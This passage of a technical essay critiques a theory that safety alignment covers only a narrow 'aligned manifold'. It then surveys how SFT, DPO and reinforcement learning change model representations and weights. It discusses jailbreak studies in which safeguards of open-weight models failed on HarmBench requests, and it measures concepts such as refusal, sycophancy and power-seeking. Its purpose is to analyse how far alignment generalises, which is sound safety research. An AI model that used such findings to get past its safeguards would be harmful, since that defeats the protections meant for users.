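θ is the model's weights, *L*ₐ is the loss on the alignment data, *R* is a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. In RLHF, *L*ₐ is the average reward with its sign reversed, and *R* is the usual KL penalty. For SFT, Lian and colleagues define *R* as the squared distance between the new weights and the pretrained ones. Ordinary SFT has no such penalty, so the framework describes only a variant of it. They see a conflict between the loss and the penalty, because the penalty preserves the pretrained model's harmful knowledge along with its useful knowledge.

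Lemma 1 says that alignment data cover only part of what the model saw in pretraining. Let *S* be the set of aligned inputs, meaning inputs of the kind that alignment training uses, and let *U* be the rest of the pretraining distribution. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives a positive probability. The lemma is then:

support of alignment data ⊆ *S* ⊊ *S* ∪ *U* = support of pretraining data

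The symbol ⊊ means that *S* is strictly smaller than the whole. This is true by definition unless *U*, the part of the pretraining distribution outside *S*, is empty.

Lian and colleagues also give practical reasons for the gap. Alignment data often amount to less than 0.1% of the pretraining corpus, they follow a narrower range of formats, and developers curate them to exclude harmful content. The last reason is often wrong, because safety training normally includes harmful requests paired with refusals, and preference data can include harmful answers marked as the worse choice. The other two are true of most machine learning systems, which can still work despite them. A spam filter, for example, can sort emails correctly even though almost none of them were in its training data.

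The alignment training examples lie inside *S*, but *S* can also contain many inputs that nobody trained on, and the rest of the theory treats all of them as protected. Lian and colleagues therefore assume that alignment spreads from the training examples to everything else in *S*. They also need a reason why it should stop at the boundary of *S*, and they try to give one in Lemma 2.

### Lemma 2: from no signal to no effect

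According to Lemma 2, the gradient of the alignment loss effectively vanishes for any input outside *S*. A gradient lists how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and training uses it to update the weights. The lemma bounds its size, averaged over pretraining inputs:

size of the gradient of *L*ₐ ≤ ε √*m*

Here *m* is the share of the pretraining distribution that lies in *S*, and ε is the largest the gradient can be there. If *m* is one in 10,000, the bound is ε/100. The gradient of the penalty *R* doesn't shrink this way, so Lian and colleagues conclude that the penalty dominates outside *S* and pulls the model back to its pretrained behaviour.

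The proof of the bound splits the average into a part inside *S* and a part outside it, and sets the outside part to zero on the grounds that the gradient is zero or undefined there. But the gradient of *L*ₐ doesn't depend on which input the model later receives. It is a single list of numbers that developers calculate from the alignment examples and use to change weights that serve every input. Inputs outside *S* contribute nothing to the gradient because there are no training examples there, but that doesn't mean the update has no effect on them.

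Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analysed how learning one example changes a model's predictions on others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies their formula to the first token of an answer. After one small training step on an input *x*, the log-probabilities at a different input *x*′ change by approximately

−η *A*(*x*′) *K*(*x*′, *x*) *G*(*x*)

The step size is η, and *G*(*x*) is the training signal at *x*. The matrix *K*(*x*′, *x*) measures how much the model's outputs at the two inputs depend on the same weights, and *A*(*x*′) converts changes in token scores into changes in log-probability. Lemma 2 shows only that *x*′ has no training signal of its own. The change at *x*′ depends on the signal at *x* and on *K*, which Lian and colleagues don't analyse.

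The four invented requests from the first section show how this works. Suppose the model's tendency to refuse is a weighted sum of a representation's two numbers, and developers train it to refuse only the harmful chemistry request, at (3, 2). Each training step adds a small multiple of (3, 2) to the two weights. The refusal score of any other request then changes in proportion to its inner product with (3, 2). For a multiple of 0.1, the changes are:

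| Request | Representation | Change in refusal score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, chemistry (trained) | (3, 2) | +1.3 |
| Harmful, computing | (3, 4) | +1.7 |
| Harmless, chemistry | (1, 1) | +0.5 |
| Harmless, computing | (1, 3) | +0.9 |

The harmful computing request never appeared in training, yet its refusal score rises the most. The harmless requests also move towards refusal, a side effect that the method in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* is meant to reduce. An input at (2, −3) would not change, and one at (1, −3) would become less likely to trigger a refusal. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a similar effect in real models, where training on one set of inputs worsens performance on another. So safety on an input that has no training signal may improve, stay the same or deteriorate.

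Preference tuning in English alone can make a model much less toxic in other languages. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used DPO to make models less toxic, with 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, all in English. They then sampled 25 continuations for each of about 1,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, and measured the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation. Averaged over 17 languages, that share fell from 46.8% to 3.9% in mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, and from 64.2% to 20.1% in Llama 3 8B.

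Li and colleagues traced the transfer to feedforward neurons that responded to toxic prompts in several languages. Training on English reduced these neurons' activity in all of those languages. In mGPT, the improvement was smallest for Hindi, Korean and Czech. Transfer was stronger for languages in which the model was better at matching sentences to their English translations. One would expect this pattern if the effect on an untrained input depends on how much it shares with the trained ones.

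The argument about the penalty *R* also has problems. In the RLHF version of the loss, Lian and colleagues average the KL penalty over the same prompts as the reward. If the reward has no influence outside those prompts, the penalty has none either and cannot pull the model back. They also claim that the ratio of the two gradients, ‖∇*L*ₐ‖ / (γ‖∇*R*‖), approaches zero as an input moves away from *S*, but neither gradient depends on that input. At a minimum of the combined loss, ∇*L*ₐ and γ∇*R* cancel, so the ratio is 1 unless both gradients are zero.

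### Theorem 1: the two-case distribution

Theorem 1 gives the probability π(*y*|*x*) that the aligned model answers *y* to an input *x*, in terms of the base model's probability *p*(*y*|*x*):

- for *x* in *S*: π(*y*|*x*) = *p*(*y*|*x*) exp(*a* − γ*c*) / *Z*(*x*)
- for any other *x*: π(*y*|*x*) = *p*(*y*|*x*) exp(−γ*c*)

The alignment term *a* is high for safe answers and low for harmful ones, *c* is a non-negative penalty for deviating from pretraining, and *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities sum to one. Both *a* and *c* can vary with the input and the answer. The case inside *S* is the KL-regularised optimum from the previous section with an extra penalty. Lian and colleagues derive the other case by using Lemma 2 to set *a* to zero, so the lemma's mistake carries over to the theorem. They solve a separate optimisation problem for each input, as if the model had separate weights for each.

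The formula for inputs outside *S* also lacks a normaliser. Lian and colleagues derive one and then approximate it as 1. Suppose the base model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.5 each, and γ*c* is 0 for one and 1 for the other. The formula gives them 0.5 and 0.18, which sum to 0.68. With the correct normaliser they would be 0.73 and 0.27.

Since *c* is never negative, the formula can only lower probabilities, so they sum to one only if *c* is zero for every answer the base model might give. In that case, the aligned model is identical to the base model on every input outside *S*. This prediction would be precise and testable if there were a clear rule for which inputs are outside *S*. The Chinese and Russian prompts in the toxicity experiment were certainly not in the English training data, yet the models' behaviour on them changed substantially. Lian and colleagues could reply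 that these prompts still belong to *S*, because their theory allows the mapping that defines *S* to take many forms. But defining *S* more broadly makes the theory less useful for predicting where safeguards fail.

### Theorem 2: the bounds on risk

Theorem 2 defines the risk ρ(*x*) as the average harmfulness of the model's answers to *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1. For inputs in *S*, it gives an upper bound:

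ρ(*x*) ≤ exp(−E[*a*] + γ E[*c*])

Lian and colleagues set the harmfulness of each answer to exp(−*X*), where *X* = *a* − γ*c*. The risk is then E[exp(−*X*)], where E denotes an average over the aligned model's answers. They claim that this risk is at most exp(−E[*X*]), but it is at least that large. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a function that curves upwards, such as exp(−*X*), is at least the function's value at the average.

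A coin toss shows the error. Let *X* be 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its average is 1. The average of exp(−*X*) is (1 + 0.135)/2, or 0.57, while exp(−1) is 0.37, so the supposed upper bound on the risk is lower than the risk. The correct inequality appears in the proof just before the step that reverses it.

A looser version, which replaces the averages with the worst possible values of *a* and *c*, does follow from the same definition of harm, but it is of very little use. The worst value of *a* belongs to a harmful answer, and a good alignment term makes that value very low. If it is −5, the bound is at least exp(5), or about 148, for a quantity that can't exceed 1.

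For inputs outside *S*, the theorem gives a lower bound:

ρ(*x*) ≥ ½ (ρ₀ − γ Δ Ω)₊

Here ρ₀ is the risk of the pretrained model, Δ is the greatest distance that alignment can have moved the weights, and Ω measures the size of the penalty's gradient. The subscript plus sign means that negative values count as zero. Lian and colleagues state this bound without deriving it. They call the limit on Δ a Lipschitz assumption, but such an assumption would limit how fast the risk changes with the weights, which neither Δ nor Ω measures.

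The bound fails in a simple case if ρ₀ is a single figure for the whole pretrained model, as the notation suggests. Without any alignment, Δ is zero, and the theorem implies that every input outside *S* carries at least half the model's overall risk. If that risk is 0.04, an unfinished bread recipe would have a risk of at least 0.02, which is absurd. Letting ρ₀ vary by input would remove this counterexample but wouldn't supply the missing derivation.

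A similar bound can be proved. If the risk at every input changes by at most *k* for each unit of distance the weights move, the aligned model's risk at *x* is at least the base model's risk at *x* minus *k*Δ. But this bound holds both inside and outside *S*, so it gives no reason to think that alignment works in one and not the other.

Lian and colleagues also take the bound to mean that a stronger penalty (a higher γ) makes a model more dangerous outside *S*. But in the formula, a higher γ lowers the guaranteed risk. With ρ₀ at 0.4 and ΔΩ at 0.1, the bound is 0.15 when γ is 1, 0.05 when γ is 3, and zero when γ is 4 or more. A stronger penalty might keep the weights closer to their starting point and so reduce Δ, but the theorem doesn't relate γ to Δ.

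### The manifold

The geometry appears in a supplement to the main argument. Lian and colleagues take a function *E* that maps each aligned input to a vector of *d* numbers, and define the aligned manifold as the set of resulting vectors, *M* = *E*(*S*). They call *E* smooth, but its inputs are discrete token sequences. With a finite vocabulary and a limited length, there are finitely many sequences, so *M* is a finite set of points. They acknowledge that the inputs are discrete but assume that *M* is locally smooth. The weekday experiments show why that assumption needs testing.

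The definition also doesn't limit *M* to safe content. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so many harmful requests are aligned inputs and their vectors belong to *M*. A request for a nerve agent can therefore be on the aligned manifold. The definition doesn't specify a layer or token position for *E*, or whether *E* uses the base or the aligned model, so nobody could calculate *M* from the definition alone.

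One proposition is meant to describe how safety decays as an input moves away from *M*. Its geometric factor is the length of the gradient of the distance to *M*, after projection onto the directions perpendicular to *M*. In Euclidean space, this gradient is already perpendicular to *M* and has length 1, because moving one step directly away from a smooth surface increases the distance by one step. The factor is therefore the same near *M* as far from it, so any decay would have to come from the alignment term. The theory has no formula for how that term changes with distance.

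Lian and colleagues give no corresponding definition of the pretrained "knowledge manifold" or its harmful part, so the claim of global connection has no clear meaning. In topology, a space is path-connected if a continuous path within the space joins any two of its points. Applying this to a language model would require specifying which representations belong to the space, then showing that a path inside the space joins any two of them. Lian and colleagues neither prove nor measure this.

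Even a proof of connectedness might provide little information about safety. If Mabrok's hypothesis is right and all the representations at a layer lie on one connected surface, then representations of bread recipes are connected to representations of nerve agents, but so are representations of every other topic. The surface would also be connected in a model trained without any chemistry.

### What the attack results can show

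Lian and colleagues tested 23 open-weight models on 300 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, and in 19 of the models the safeguards failed on every request. This is strong evidence that inputs could elicit harmful answers from those models. But many of the models already had weak safeguards. On average, they complied with about 39% of the requests when asked directly.

The result doesn't test the geometric claim, because changing a single token can move a representation from one place to another without passing through anything in between. A prompt could therefore reach harmful content in a region that is disconnected from the rest of the space. Every attempt could also fail in a fully connected space if the model had learned to refuse throughout it.

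The result also does not test Theorem 1, according to which the base and aligned models behave almost identically outside *S*. Testing that requires giving both models the same inputs and comparing their answers. A search for inputs that defeat the safeguards can show that such inputs exist, but Theorem 2 applies to every input outside *S*, including the vast majority that nobody would choose for an attack. The results are equally consistent with the simpler explanation that the models learned to recognise too narrow a range of harmful requests.

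The differences between models also count against a single geometric explanation. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) mapped where three models misbehave, using features of behaviour instead of activations. It found that one model was weak almost everywhere, another had scattered pockets of weakness, and the third was strongly resistant.

Later that year, the same group's *Semantic Representation Attack Against Aligned Large Language Models* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2025) again reported high success rates against aligned models, but it based its theoretical guarantees on answers that share a meaning. Its summary doesn't mention safety regions or a connected manifold. No published reply appears to have examined the original proofs.

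### Safety may generalise less widely than knowledge

A weaker claim survives these objections. Safety training covers far fewer languages, formats and subjects than pretraining, so a model might understand a request in an unusual setting without recognising that it should refuse. This requires only that safety training generalises less widely than knowledge does, and there is some evidence for that. Earlier studies cited by Li and colleagues found that safeguards against malicious instructions transferred poorly between languages, even to widely used ones such as Chinese. Training to reduce toxic language seems to transfer more easily.

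*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) presents theory and experiments suggesting that working out how to do a task safely can be inherently more complex than working out how to do it at all. An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by taking actions, may therefore learn from its training tasks how to complete new ones but not how to complete them safely. If so, adding more safety examples from the same few tasks won't be enough.

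However, safety does sometimes transfer. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), agents had limited permissions and could gain by exceeding them. Training for task success alone increased violations on new tasks. Safety training reduced them on 24 new tasks, even when the researchers reworded the permissions. Models trained with one overall allowance also respected a separate allowance for each account. The models used expanded permissions when they received them, so they hadn't just become reluctant to act.

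These results are compatible, since a new wording of a familiar rule is a smaller change than a new task with its own hazards. But they show that the protection from safety training does not always end sharply at the edge of the training data. How far this protection extends depends on the task, the model and the training, so researchers have to measure it in each case.

### How to test the stronger claim

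Testing the claim about generalisation would require a measure of how far each input lies from the alignment data. Researchers would have to choose this measure in advance, and ideally compute it with a separate model, so that they couldn't label an input as "outside" merely because the safeguards failed on it. They could then give the same inputs to the base and aligned models and plot the differences in their predictions and rates of harmful answers against distance. If Theorem 1 is right, both differences should fall to zero outside the aligned set. A gradual decline, or large differences far from the alignment data, would fit ordinary partial generalisation better.

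To test the claim about shape, researchers would have to examine the models' internal representations. They could choose a layer and a token position, collect representations of many harmless and harmful texts from both models, and check whether the harmful ones form a separate piece. For this they could use persistent homology, which tracks the pieces and holes in a cloud of points across different scales. They would also have to test the gaps between the observed points, as Gupta and colleagues did for weekdays, since any cloud of points looks connected at a coarse enough scale.

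The most important control would be a similar model pretrained without the harmful texts. If its representations of harmful and harmless requests were just as connected, the connection couldn't be evidence of surviving harmful knowledge. If they were clearly less connected, and the difference predicted how easily each model could produce correct harmful content, the result would support the claim. *DANGERLENS* (2026) uses part of this design. It tests whether the internal states of paired aligned models differ before re-exposure, then checks the result against their behaviour afterwards.

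## Measuring the whole representation space before and after alignment

To compare a base model with its aligned version, researchers usually run both on the same texts, collect thousands of representations from each, and summarize them with a few statistics. Some statistics measure how widely a model's representations spread, and others measure how similarly the two models arrange the texts.

### Measures of spread

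Any cloud of representations has a set of perpendicular directions along which it varies, from the direction with the most variance to the one with the least. The variance along direction *i* is an eigenvalue of the cloud's covariance matrix. If *p*ᵢ is that direction's share of the total variance, the effective rank, or RankMe, is

exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

Four directions with equal variance give an effective rank of 4. If their shares of the variance are instead 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the effective rank is about 1.18, although the representations still vary along all four directions.

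The eigenvalue decay rate also describes this spread. In language models, the *i*-th eigenvalue is roughly proportional to *i* to the power −α, so a larger α means the variance falls off faster. With four directions and α = 1, the eigenvalues are in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the effective rank is about 3.5. With α = 2, the proportions are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16, and the effective rank is about 2.4. Neither measure depends on which directions the cloud occupies, so two models could use entirely different directions and get the same score.

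### Measures of similarity

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two models arrange the same texts. For each model, researchers subtract the average representation from each text's representation and tabulate the inner product of every pair. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, each treated as a vector.

Suppose a base model places four requests on one axis by subject, with two chemistry requests at 1 and two computing requests at −1. If the aligned model rotates this arrangement or doubles its scale, CKA is 1. If it instead places the requests by harmfulness, with one request on each subject at 1 and the other at −1, CKA is 0. If it keeps the subject axis and adds an equally long axis for harmfulness, CKA is about 0.71, even though the original arrangement is intact. A low score therefore doesn't show that the aligned model has lost any of the base model's structure.

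*Unraveling Syntax* (2025), which uses CKA to compare separately trained networks, points out that a high score doesn't identify which features they share. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) discusses a bias in the standard calculation that pushes the score towards 1, even for random and unrelated data, as the number of dimensions grows relative to the number of samples. Language models have thousands of dimensions, so a comparison based on a few hundred texts needs a correction or a random baseline.

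A local variant, CKNNA, counts only pairs of texts that are near neighbours in both models. Suppose two texts are about rivers and two are about kings, and each text is closest to the other one on its subject. CKNNA can then use the river pair and the king pair, but it leaves out the four mixed pairs.

Principal angles compare two flat subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest that remains among directions perpendicular to those already chosen. A floor and a ramp that rises at 30 degrees share a horizontal line, so their principal angles are 0 and 30 degrees. Projector overlap is the average of the squared cosines of these angles, here (1 + 0.75)/2, or 0.875. It ranges from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones.

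CKA ignores rotation and principal angles measure it, so they can give different results for the same pair of models. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compared a base model with its instruct version by grouping tokens according to each of eight features and averaging the representations in each group. On text that the instruct model hadn't written, the averages pointed in broadly the same directions as in the base model, with cosines of 0.33 to 0.74 for all but one feature. On the instruct model's own output, the cosines were negative for every feature, from −0.06 to −0.38, yet CKA was at least 0.79 for six of the eight, so the averages had largely kept their arrangement but pointed in different directions.

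### Effective rank through training

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured the spread of last-layer representations throughout training. In the OLMo 2 and Pythia models, pretraining had three phases. Effective rank collapsed during the first steps, while the learning rate was still rising. It then grew two- to threefold as the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data. It shrank in the last phase, when most of the improvement on factual questions occurred. A base model's effective rank therefore depends partly on when its developers stopped pretraining, so it isn't a fixed baseline for judging the effects of alignment.

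Li and colleagues studied post-training using the public checkpoints of Tülu 3.1, which was trained from Llama 3.1 8B with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Effective rank rose steadily during SFT, rose again during DPO and fell during RLVR. They note that DPO's loss has the same form as the contrastive losses used to train image models, and that those losses also increase effective rank as the network learns to separate good examples from bad ones.

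As effective rank fell under RLVR, the model's answers became less varied. After 2,400 steps, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than the starting model with 16 attempts per problem, but fewer with 256. The starting model was less reliable but found a wider range of solutions. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational, so the lower effective rank may not have caused the loss of variety.

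The Tülu stages train models on much more than safety, so these changes can't be attributed to safety training. Effective rank could rise in a model that learned to refuse and kept all its harmful knowledge, or in one that lost some of that knowledge while learning many other things.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked a different property through the same stages in OLMo 2 7B. The model had to recall information given earlier in its context. Its failures fell from 194 in 400 to 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. A probe's accuracy in decoding that information rose from 0.787 to 0.953 after SFT and then levelled off. SFT made the largest difference, but the base model may already have represented the information in a form that the probe decoded less accurately.

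### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

Several experiments suggest that SFT moves representations further than reinforcement learning does. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on new tasks, using either SFT or reinforcement learning, the latter with a simple reward for success and no KL penalty. They then took models with similar accuracy on the new task and compared how these models and the starting model represented random Wikipedia paragraphs. Similarity to the starting model, measured by CKNNA, was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT.

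Matching the models on accuracy strengthens this comparison, since otherwise one method might have taught the model more. But the experiment measured the effects of further training on mathematics, science questions and tool use in an already aligned instruct model, so it does not measure how safety training changes a base model.

The source of the training answers seems to matter more than the algorithm. The SFT answers for mathematics and science came from other models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, whereas reinforcement learning uses answers the model has just generated. When Shenfeld and colleagues ran SFT on the model's own correct answers, sampling new ones as training went on, it behaved much like reinforcement learning. SimPO, a preference method that uses a fixed set of good and bad answers, behaved much like ordinary SFT. These comparisons measured forgetting and changes in output probabilities,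 so they don't establish what SimPO did to the model's representations.

Changes in representations also predicted forgetting only moderately well. In a small image-classification experiment, the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while distances between activations explained 52 to 55%. A model's representations can therefore change a lot without a proportionate loss of ability.

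Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked at behaviour closer to safety in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. They trained four aligned models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics or programming, then tested 15 aspects of alignment, including refusal, truthfulness and sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the evidence. Scores moved by an average of 4.96 percentage points after SFT and 1.53 after RLVR. After SFT, 28 of the 60 combinations of model and test improved and 30 got worse.

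They also measured the distance between a model's average representations of positive and negative examples of seven concepts, such as refusal and power-seeking. SFT reduced several of these distances, while RLVR mostly preserved them. Across the trained checkpoints, changes in distance correlated with changes in behaviour, with absolute coefficients from 0.57 to 0.95 (0.81 for refusal). The correlation was negative for sycophancy and power-seeking, so a shrinking distance doesn't always mean worse behaviour.

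This kind of distance is more relevant to alignment than a score for the whole space, but it can also mislead. It doesn't change if the two averages rotate together, and it shrinks if the model scales down all its representations, even when the concepts get no closer relative to everything else. Behaviour can also recover without the representations doing so, as in some SFT runs where scores such as sycophancy returned partway to their starting level while the representations kept moving away from theirs.

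### Behavioural charts

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, narrowed the comparison to the part of a model associated with one behaviour. They studied sycophancy and repetition, in which a model gets stuck producing the same words. For each behaviour, they built what they call a chart:

1. They collected examples with and without the behaviour and recorded the activity of the units inside each feedforward layer, averaged over the relevant tokens.
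2. They trained a sparse classifier to tell the two groups apart and kept the units whose activity counted towards the behaviour.
3. They found the main directions of variation among those units and kept enough of them to explain 90% of the variance.

The result is a flat subspace, although the paper also uses the word "manifold". A second version of the chart shows how much each unit contributes to its layer's output instead of how active it is.

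Wang and colleagues built charts for 23 models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. The classifier selected only 20 to 61 units for repetition and 42 to 101 for sycophancy. Amplifying the directions in the repetition charts increased repetition in every model, so those charts have some causal connection to the behaviour.

They also compared sycophancy charts between models by correlating the best-matched coordinates. The average correlation was 0.75 between a base model and its own instruct version, 0.63 between models of the same family and 0.48 between models of different families. On average, then, a model's charts before and after post-training were more alike than those of two models from the same family. The public models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one training method.

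To separate the effects of SFT and DPO, Wang and colleagues used each method to train Llama 3.1 8B to increase or decrease each behaviour, then compared the resulting charts with the base model's. They also measured retention, which is how well the base model's chart separates examples of the behaviour in the trained model, divided by how well the trained model's own chart does.

| Training goal | Overlap and mean angle after SFT | Overlap and mean angle after DPO | Retention after SFT | Retention after DPO |
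| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More repetition | 0.693, 27.8° | 0.960, 3.6° | 0.94 | 1.10 |
| Less repetition | 0.711, 25.8° | 0.920, 7.2° | 0.94 | 1.05 |
| More sycophancy | 0.773, 24.7° | 0.938, 10.1° | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Less sycophancy | 0.804, 22.0° | 0.939, 9.7° | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The overlap with the base chart averaged 0.745 after SFT and 0.939 after DPO, and the mean angles were 25.07 and 7.64 degrees, respectively. Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite a behaviour's geometry, while reward training mostly "reweights" it by changing how often the model enters the old structure or how strongly that structure affects the output.

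"Rewrites" seems too strong a word for what SFT does. The charts turned noticeably after SFT, but the old chart kept between 81 and 97% of the new chart's power to separate examples, so it is unlikely that the behaviour moved somewhere else.

DPO may also have moved the charts less because it changed the behaviour less. On one of the paper's two behavioural scores for sycophancy, the SFT model scored 0.886 when trained to increase the behaviour and 0.442 when trained to decrease it. The corresponding DPO scores were much closer, at 0.370 and 0.342. A fairer test would compare SFT and DPO models whose behaviour had changed by the same amount, as Shenfeld and colleagues did for accuracy.

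A small average angle can also hide a large turn in a few directions. After DPO for more repetition, the overlap was 0.960. If every direction in the chart had turned equally, each angle would have been about 11.5 degrees, but the mean was only 3.6 degrees. Some directions must therefore have turned much further than the rest, and these could matter most for the behaviour.

The claim about reward training in general also rests on narrow evidence, since DPO was the only reward-training method in the controlled runs. Neither behaviour involves harmful knowledge.

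### Does DPO expand representations or preserve them?

Li and colleagues found that DPO increased effective rank, while Wang and colleagues found that it largely preserved the base model's charts. These findings don't necessarily conflict.

Suppose four directions hold 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 of the variance, and training evens it out until each holds a quarter. Effective rank rises from 1.18 to 4, but the four directions still span the same subspace, so its overlap with the original is 1. Now suppose training instead rotates the representations into four directions that the model wasn't using. Effective rank stays at 1.18, but the overlap falls to 0. Spread and orientation can therefore change independently, and DPO could increase spread while leaving orientation mostly unchanged.

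Another difference is that Li and colleagues measured all the variance in the last layer, whereas Wang and colleagues measured a few dozen feedforward units chosen for their link to one behaviour. DPO could add new directions elsewhere in the model without affecting those units. The training differed too, because Tülu applies DPO to a model that has already been through SFT, while the high overlaps come from applying DPO directly to a base model.

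Wang and colleagues tested DPO after SFT, the order developers normally use, and found less overlap with the base model's chart than after SFT alone. For repetition, the overlap fell from about 0.70 to about 0.60. Adding DPO therefore did not preserve or restore the base chart, though most of the displacement had already happened during SFT.

It is less clear whether DPO belongs with reinforcement learning. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) used crosscoders to match features between models and found large feature turnover after SFT but little after reinforcement learning, consistent with the difference in CKNNA. But DPO, like SimPO, normally trains on a fixed set of answers, and SimPO's forgetting resembled that of SFT. Unlike SimPO, DPO uses a reference model, which may keep the trained model closer to its starting point. Calculating effective rank, CKNNA and principal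 angles on the same DPO checkpoints and texts would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measures and how much from the training.

### Singular values of the weights

Researchers have looked for the same patterns in the weights. Any weight matrix can be broken down into pairs of input and output directions. The matrix maps each input direction to its paired output direction and scales it by a factor called a singular value. A matrix that sends (1, 0) to (2, 0) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged has singular values of 2 and 1. If training makes it send (1, 0) to (0, 2) and (0, 1) to (1, 0), the singular values are still 2 and 1, although both outputs have changed.

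Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, compared weights before and after post-training in 12 sequences of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The lists of singular values were almost identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.9999 at every stage. They then split each update into three parts. Reshaping changes the strengths of existing connections between input and output directions, rotation connects existing input directions to different output directions, and routing uses directions outside the original matrix's connections.

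Qi and colleagues tested which parts mattered by leaving out the reshaping part and running the models on five mathematics benchmarks. In 24 of the 25 cases where post-training had improved the average score by at least a point, the model without reshaping stayed within 4.3 points of the full one. The exception, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the output of the far larger DeepSeek R1, lost 20.3 points and often kept reconsidering its answer without finishing.

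The count of 24 makes the evidence against reshaping look stronger than it is, because in most cases the reshaping part was tiny and removing a random part of the same size made just as little difference. Only two sequences, one of them the exception, had a reshaping part large enough for a useful comparison. In the other, removing it caused a drop of 4.3 points, while removing a random part of equal size caused a drop of 15.2, so reshaping was unusually unimportant there.

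*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) gives another reason not to treat stable singular values as evidence that post-training is superficial. It calculated the effective rank of the weight matrices themselves, from their singular values, for seven pairs of base and instruct models. Post-training and random updates of the same size both changed the effective rank by at most 0.5%. Yet in Qwen3-0.6B, the random update cut accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 59.5% to between 4 and 6%, even though the effective rank barely changed.

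The weights also don't show the clear difference between SFT and reinforcement learning that appears in the representations. Qi and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning followed SFT, SFT accounted for nearly all the distance the weights moved. But in controlled runs from the same starting model, the two methods' updates were nearly identical in size and direction. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, measured the principal angles between old and new singular vectors and found that the curves for the two methods coincided. A follow-up, *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), found that restoring the old singular vectors affected performance much more than restoring the old singular values.

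Qi and colleagues didn't study activations, so their weight results don't refute the differences in CKNNA. But the results do suggest that "SFT rewrites and reinforcement learning preserves" isn't true of the two algorithms in general.

### Small changes that decide behaviour

A model's decision to refuse could depend on a direction that contributes almost nothing to the total variance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four requests have these representations, where the first number encodes the subject and the second encodes harmfulness:

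| Request | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, chemistry | (10, 1) | (10, 0) |
| Harmless, chemistry | (10, −1) | (10, 0) |
| Harmful, computing | (−10, 1) | (−10, 0) |
| Harmless, computing | (−10, −1) | (−10, 0) |

After training, the representations no longer separate harmful requests from harmless ones on the same subject, so any behaviour that relied on that distinction has to change. Yet CKA between the two columns is 0.99995, effective rank falls only from 1.06 to 1, and the main direction of variation stays the same.

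CKA is especially insensitive here because it gives disproportionate weight to high-variance components. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that when one component of the data changes, the effect on CKA grows with the square of that component's variance. In the example, harmfulness accounts for about 1% of the variance, so it has roughly one ten-thousandth of the influence on the score.

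Real models rely on directions with little variance. When Li and colleagues deleted the ten directions with the most variance from the last layer of OLMo 2 7B, its accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept those ten and deleted everything else, accuracy fell to 15.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Keeping the top 50 raised it only to 30.8%. The model could do this task almost as well without the directions that dominate a measure like CKA, because the information it needed lay among the many directions with less variance.

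The choice of texts also limits what the score can show. A CKNNA of 0.94 on Wikipedia paragraphs reflects only Wikipedia's subjects and style, and a random sample will contain few requests for help with a crime. Developers could erase all of a model's knowledge about making one nerve agent and leave the score almost unchanged, or they could retrain its style so heavily that the score dropped to 0.56 while that knowledge stayed intact. Testing whether harmful knowledge survived requires texts about that knowledge and a comparison of the particular concepts involved.

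## Which concepts carry over from the base model to the aligned model

Post-training usually leaves a model's architecture unchanged, so researchers can compare how the base and aligned models encode a concept by taking its representation from one model and putting it in the same place in the other. If the receiving model then behaves as it would with its own representation, the two models encode the concept in compatible ways. CKA can't show this, because it ignores rotations that could make one model's representations useless to the other.

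### Patching facts between models

Researchers call this method activation patching. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used it on pairs of statements that differ in one place, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". The models first saw four solved examples, then had to label the statement TRUE or FALSE. The experiment had three steps:

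1. Run a model on the true statement and record its representation at every layer and token position.
2. Run a model on the false statement and note how much more likely it makes FALSE than TRUE.
3. Run the second model on the false statement again, but overwrite one representation with the recorded one from the same layer and position.

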